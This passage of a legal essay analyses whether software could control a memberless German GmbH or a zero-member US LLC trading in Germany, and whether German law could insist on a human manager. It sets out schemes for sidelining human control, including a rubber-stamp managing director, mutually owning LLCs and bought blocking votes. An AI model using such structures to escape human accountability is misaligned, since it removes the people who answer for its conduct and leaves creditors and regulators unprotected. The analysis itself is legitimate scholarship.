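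Ponßen's proposals for companies that run themselves centre on this link between limited liability and individual responsibility. He defends the old rule that managers must be human, but not unconditionally. He argues that AI can solve problems but cannot bear responsibility, and that the rule has a new purpose because it ensures that some human does. Lieder gives a similar reason, that software lacks personal liability and accountability.

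Lieder also argues that only humans have original creative power. This argument is weaker than the one from responsibility, which would hold even if software managed companies better than people do. The creativity argument depends on what software can do at a given time, and elsewhere in the same chapter Lieder lists creative and original ideas among the major benefits AI could bring to management.

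It still allows exceptions where something else can substitute for personal responsibility. Ponßen considers more equity or compulsory insurance to pay for harm, and technical verification before a system starts. Under the heading of alignment by design, he also discusses banning an explicit final goal and setting context-dependent requirements for robustness. The storage company illustrates the reason for the ban, since a system whose only aim is to maximise the number of stored files might pursue it at the expense of everything the founder forgot to mention.

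Ponßen considers the investment stock corporation and the optional bodies of a GmbH, such as an advisory board, for smaller-scale experiments. The optional bodies are more interesting for the memberless GmbH. Under § 52 GmbHG, the stock-corporation rules for a voluntary supervisory board, including the requirement that its members be human, apply unless the articles provide otherwise. A founder could therefore try to give software a seat on such a board, though the appointment could be challenged because software lacks legal capacity.

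### The director who only approves

A founder who must appoint a human managing director can choose one who defers to the software. The storage company, for example, could hire a retired accountant who signs whatever the software proposes. The company would formally meet § 6(2), but the software would make every decision.

This is easier to do in a GmbH than in a stock corporation. A stock corporation's management board runs the company on its own responsibility, whereas § 37 GmbHG obliges a GmbH's managing directors to observe restrictions in the articles and in members' resolutions. Before leaving, the founder could write into the articles that the managing director must follow the software's recommendations. Lieder's ban on committing to the output in advance concerns stock corporations and may not fully apply to a GmbH.

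But the managing director has some duties that the articles cannot remove. The accountant must keep proper books, protect the share capital, file for insolvency in time and refuse any instruction that would break the law. A breach can make the accountant personally liable, so the accountant has good reason to read the software's proposals and sometimes reject them, in which case the software is no longer in full control. If the accountant never rejects a proposal, the arrangement works only because the accountant is neglecting these duties.

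The arrangement might still work for a long time. A memberless GmbH has no members to pursue the accountant for damages. An insolvency administrator could bring the claim, but only if the company fails. Section 6(5) GmbHG makes members liable if they knowingly or through gross negligence let an ineligible person run the business. This rule might apply to the founder for the period before leaving, but it refers to a "person", and a court would have to read that word broadly to include software.

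Courts are stricter with insolvency administrators. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof 2016) held that an insolvency judge can keep applicants off the list of candidates with good reason to suspect they will not do the job personally. No judge examines the accountant in this way before a GmbH makes the appointment.

The accountant may also matter less than the programmers, who Bayern and colleagues feared would gain informal influence. A human managing director can partly limit that influence, because the director hires the programmer and can end the contract, but this helps little if the director cannot tell what a change to the model will do. German courts sometimes treat people who run a GmbH without an appointment as *de facto* managing directors, with the same liability, but they look for conduct towards outsiders. A programmer can change what the accountant signs by retraining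 the model, without ever dealing with a customer or a bank. The commercial register will still name the accountant as the person in charge.

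## The US LLC compared, and whether one could operate in Germany

Bayern's method fails in Germany for two reasons. A GmbH that loses its last member probably has to wind up, and a human has to manage it for as long as it trades. American LLC law is more permissive on both points, so a founder in Berlin might form an LLC in New York, withdraw from it and let it do business in Germany. This works only if American law allows the LLC to survive without members and German courts recognize it as a company.

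### Two company forms side by side

The GmbH has more mandatory rules than the LLC and is closer to the American corporation in this respect. According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, corporate managers in the United States must be natural persons, while noncorporate firms may have legal persons as managers.

| | LLC | GmbH |
|---|---|---|
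| Who may be a member | Humans and companies | Humans and companies |
| What happens when the last member leaves | Under the model statute, the company dissolves after 90 consecutive days unless the operating agreement provides otherwise. New York and Nevada set 180 days or another agreed period. | The GmbHG has no express rule. Most scholars expect dissolution. |
| Who may manage | Members or managers, including companies | Only natural persons (§ 6(2)) |
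| What the founders may change by agreement | Nearly all internal rules, including most grounds for dissolution | Many of the members' powers (§ 46), but not § 6(2) or the members' sole right to amend the articles (§ 53) |
| What ends the company | An event named in the operating agreement, the members' consent, too long a period without members, a court or a state authority | The end of a fixed term, a members' resolution, a court judgment, insolvency and the other grounds in § 60 |

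Bayern and colleagues cite § 701(a)(4) of New York's LLC law for the 180-day period and the power to agree on a different one. Nevada's statute, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, also allows agreement on a different period.

The New York section is less permissive than it looks when quoted. An LLC without members dissolves unless, within a set period, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue the company and either to become a member or to nominate someone who will. A founder who sets that period at a thousand years gives a successor that long to join, but it is less clear that the company may do without one.

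The model statute suits Bayern's argument better. Its 90-day limit does not depend on a successor joining, and in their comment the drafters treat the limit as a default rule, unlike the powers of courts and state authorities to dissolve a company.

### Scherer's objections and Bayern's reply

Matthew Scherer, the main American critic of this reading, set out his objections in blog posts and then in an article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). Bayern answered them in 2019.

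Scherer first argues from New York's definition of an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons" that a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. This is much the same as the German argument that a membership company needs members. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires" and that the same statute provides for a period without members. The commission that drafts the model statutes has also told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

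Scherer also relies on the model statute's division of LLCs into member-managed and manager-managed companies, which seems to leave no room for management by software. But the statute defines a member-managed company as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC falls into one of the two categories. Scherer's weakest argument is that New York's use of "him or her" for a manager is a "legislative Freudian slip" in favour of human control. But companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and American statutes often use "his or her" in provisions that plainly include companies.

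Bayern wins these exchanges, but he is less convincing when he argues that American law already accepts companies without members. Virginia and the model statute let an LLC be formed before it has any members, so that lawyers can keep ready-made companies "on the shelf" for clients. However, a shelf company is expected to gain a first member, just as a New York company that has lost its last member is expected to gain a new one within 180 days. Both rules allow for a temporary gap in membership, which is how most German scholars see the memberless GmbH. The American founder has a better argument from the text, because the operating agreement can change the 180-day period. A court that cared more about the purpose of the rule could still reach the German result.

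Bayern sees a simpler objection behind the technical ones, that courts would find the whole idea absurd. He answers by asking how the matter would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that no human controls the owner. The neighbours have suffered no legal wrong, and the seller received the agreed price, so there is no obvious reason for the seller to get the house back as well. If the LLC ran an online storage service instead, a court might have to undo millions of transactions.

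This reply works against neighbours, but other people would have better reasons to sue. If the founder's withdrawal had no legal effect, the founder still owned the LLC at death, and the heirs would have a strong incentive to prove it. Tax authorities and unpaid creditors might also want to know whether somebody still owns the company.

Bayern adds that dissolution does not immediately end an LLC. Winding up may take years, and non-members may run it. But as with a GmbH in liquidation, this would only help a system finish its existing business.

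### Ways around the membership rule

If American courts required LLCs to have members, Bayern would have two LLCs own each other. This arrangement probably wouldn't work for two GmbHs in Germany because neither company could vote. American corporate statutes contain a similar voting ban, but typical LLC statutes do not. The LLCs also wouldn't need to vote, since their operating agreements already require them to follow the software.

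Bayern's other solution keeps human members but makes them powerless. A founder could recruit 1,000 strangers, pay each a nominal sum to join and require 990 of them to agree before anything changes. The founder could then block any change by paying 20 of them a little more to vote no every time. More simply, four supporters of the project could require unanimity among themselves and promise by contract not to interfere. Bayern reads Scherer as accepting that such arrangements would work in practice.

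Bayern argues from the statutes and from the difficulty of challenging such a company. He cites no judgment upholding a memberless LLC run by software. In 2021 he maintained in *In the Company of Robots* that the technique works under existing law. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* describes the version with two LLCs and leaves open whether it would succeed in court.

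### LoPucki's warning and the new state laws

Lynn LoPucki of UCLA largely agrees with Bayern about what the law permits but is alarmed by it. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most company forms in most countries. Such companies can easily move between legal systems, governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they register, and states that compete for registrations have little reason to be strict.

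The claim about most company forms does not fit the GmbH or the German stock corporation, whose managers must be human. LoPucki's point about migration is more troubling for Germany, because if an LLC operating there remains governed by the law under which it was formed, § 6(2) GmbHG restrains only founders who choose a German company.

Bayern points out that in the US, Vermont lets founders of a special type of LLC hand some or all of its governance to a blockchain. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states have changed their company law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. These laws support Bayern's claim that legislatures are willing to give software authority inside a company, but they don't settle whether the company needs members, because a statute can let code govern an LLC and still require it to have an owner.

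*Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses laws in Idaho and Utah against legal personhood for AI. Snyder reports in the 2026 newsletter *archaic 4* that no such bill had been introduced in New York. Such bans may not cover Bayern's technique, in which the legal person is the LLC and not the AI. A legislature that wanted to stop the technique would do better to require every LLC to have a human member or manager with the power to overrule the software.

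### Which humans other forms keep

Swiss and British law, as Bayern and colleagues described them in 2017, differ in the human involvement they require. A Swiss foundation has no members, but it needs a board of at least three humans, who risk liability for decisions they leave to the software. A public authority also supervises the foundation permanently. A British limited liability partnership needs no board, and its two members can both be companies that agree to adopt the system's acts as the partnership's own. Members must still authenticate its accounts. If both members withdrew simultaneously, the partnership would continue for a while, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file. An ordinary British company must have at least one human director.

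The German section of the 2017 paper deals only with the GmbH. A German foundation would avoid the dispute about members because it has none. Mienert (2022), in *Dezentrale autonome Organisationen (DAOs) und Gesellschaftsrecht*, a Marburg dissertation that Möslein supervised, considers both the foundation and the memberless GmbH as legal forms for DAOs, organisations that run on blockchain programs. A foundation needs a board, but the German Civil Code does not reserve the seats for humans, so a company could fill the only seat. If that company is a GmbH, it has a human managing director, and the founder has only moved the human into another company. A zero-member LLC on the board would remove the human, but the state would have to recognise the foundation and would then supervise it.

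A GmbH & Co. KG would also need a human managing director, because it is run by a GmbH as general partner, the partner liable for all its debts, and that GmbH must have one.

Ponßen recounts how lawmakers failed to reserve the role of general partner for humans in the partnership limited by shares (KGaA), which combines a partnership with a stock corporation. A 1977 draft contained such a rule because the government feared a repetition of the GmbH & Co. KG. Lawmakers dropped it because they believed existing law already restricted the role to humans. Two decades later the Federal Court of Justice allowed companies to be general partners, and the legislature eventually accepted this. A foreign company without people would try to become a general partner by relying on the same missing rule.

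### Bringing an LLC to Germany

Bayern and colleagues end their paper by raising the possibility that a US LLC could operate in Germany. They consider it unclear how far a country will tolerate new uses of a foreign company form, since recognition seems to assume that the country's courts know the form and what people use it for.

A German court would first have to decide which country's law governs the company. Under the incorporation theory, it applies the law of the place where the founder formed the company. Under the real seat theory, it applies the law of the place where the company has its actual centre of management. Mienert discusses both, along with newer connecting factors for blockchain organisations, including the location of their assets, servers and developers. The storage company's real seat would be hard to find because it might rent disks in Frankfurt and Dublin and run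 its code in both cities, with nobody managing it from either.

German courts have generally applied the real seat theory to companies from outside the European Union. Under that theory, a foreign company run from Germany is treated as a partnership or, if it has only one owner, as that person doing business. A zero-member LLC has no partners and no owner, so its assets and contracts would belong to nobody.

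American companies can rely on the 1954 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation between the United States and West Germany. Article XXV requires each country to recognise the legal status of companies formed under the other's law. The Federal Court of Justice has applied this to American companies managed from Germany, so the real seat matters much less. There is some debate about whether the company also needs a genuine link with the United States, but the courts have not required much business there, so a storage service with American customers should meet any such requirement.

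The treaty defines companies as "corporations, partnerships, companies and other associations". An opponent could argue that something without members is not an association. That argument is weak if New York still treats the LLC as a company, because the treaty leaves the LLC's formation to American law. But the German judge, probably with the help of an expert opinion, would have to decide whether New York does, and therefore whether Scherer or Bayern is right.

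The LLC could become the general partner of a German limited partnership instead of trading in its own name, with a second LLC as the limited partner. The partnership would be German, and no rule would require either partner to be human. A critic could object that partnership law expects a general partner who can act and is liable for the debts, and that an LLC with no people and few assets meets this expectation only formally. German law accepted a similar weakness when it let a GmbH with limited capital become a general partner, although a GmbH has a human managing director who must answer for its conduct.

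### Could Germany insist on a human?

Even if American law governs the LLC, a German court can refuse to apply a foreign rule when the result would be manifestly incompatible with fundamental principles of German law. This public-policy exception is narrow and depends on the result in the particular case. If a German supplier sues the storage company over an unpaid bill, declaring the company non-existent would hurt the supplier, whom the exception might be expected to protect.

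Ponßen examines this exception and asks whether the natural-person requirement is an *Eingriffsnorm*, an overriding rule that German courts apply whichever country's law governs the company. If it is, an LLC operating in Germany might need a human manager even though New York law doesn't require one.

The best argument for this is that personal responsibility protects creditors and the public, who cannot negotiate over how a foreign company organises itself. But § 6(2) GmbHG refers only to the managing directors of a GmbH, and German law lets companies serve as liquidators and general partners. The EU regulation on the European company also lets companies sit on a European company's boards unless the law of its home state forbids it. Germany does forbid it, but a rule that the EU leaves to each member state is hard to present as indispensable. On balance, a court would have trouble finding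 an overriding rule without help from the legislature.

Ponßen also considers whether an overriding rule would be compatible with European law. Companies from other member states have freedom of establishment, so Germany would have to justify imposing its own rules on their management. Liechtenstein companies have the same freedom through the European Economic Area. Germany might therefore find it easier to impose a human manager on an American LLC than on a Liechtenstein company with that LLC on its board.

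### Constitutional rights without people

Bayern and colleagues left open whether an LLC operating in Germany would have full constitutional rights, none, or only some. The question would matter if the state seized its servers, refused it a licence or forbade it to publish an opinion. The argument for full rights is that a legal person needs secure property to do business, whoever is behind it. The argument for none is that companies have rights because people keep theirs when they act together, and this LLC has no people behind it. The third option is to decide separately for each right.

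Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, supports the middle course because it extends fundamental rights to domestic legal persons only as far as the nature of each right allows. The Federal Constitutional Court has often justified this extension by pointing to the people behind the legal person, which would count against a company that has none. But the court also accepts that foundations can hold fundamental rights, so a lack of members is not enough by itself to exclude a company.

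Bayern and colleagues omit the word "domestic" from their paraphrase of Article 19(3), which matters for an imported LLC. The court has extended the article to companies from other EU states, but companies from elsewhere can generally claim only procedural rights, such as the right to a fair hearing. While it lasted, a memberless GmbH could therefore have more constitutional protection than a zero-member LLC. Whether a company is domestic usually depends on its actual centre of management, which is again hard to locate when software makes the decisions.

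A litigant could also argue that human dignity rules out a machine with rights, even if company law permits one. Bayern and colleagues cite the 2004 *Omega* case, in which the European Court of Justice accepted human dignity as a reason for restricting a service from another member state. The authorities in Bonn had banned a laser game that involved pretending to kill people. The ruling suggests a dignity argument can keep out a foreign business, but the objection in *Omega* was to what the players did. It is hard to see whose dignity suffers when a company without people rents out disk space. The argument would be stronger if the company dismissed employees or evicted tenants.

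Bayern and colleagues doubt that judges will ban such companies in advance, because AI enters business gradually. They think a court might instead annul or limit particular acts on grounds of public morals. A general ban would also affect the human founder. The constitution protects the founder's freedom to set up an organisation, whether or not the finished company has any rights.
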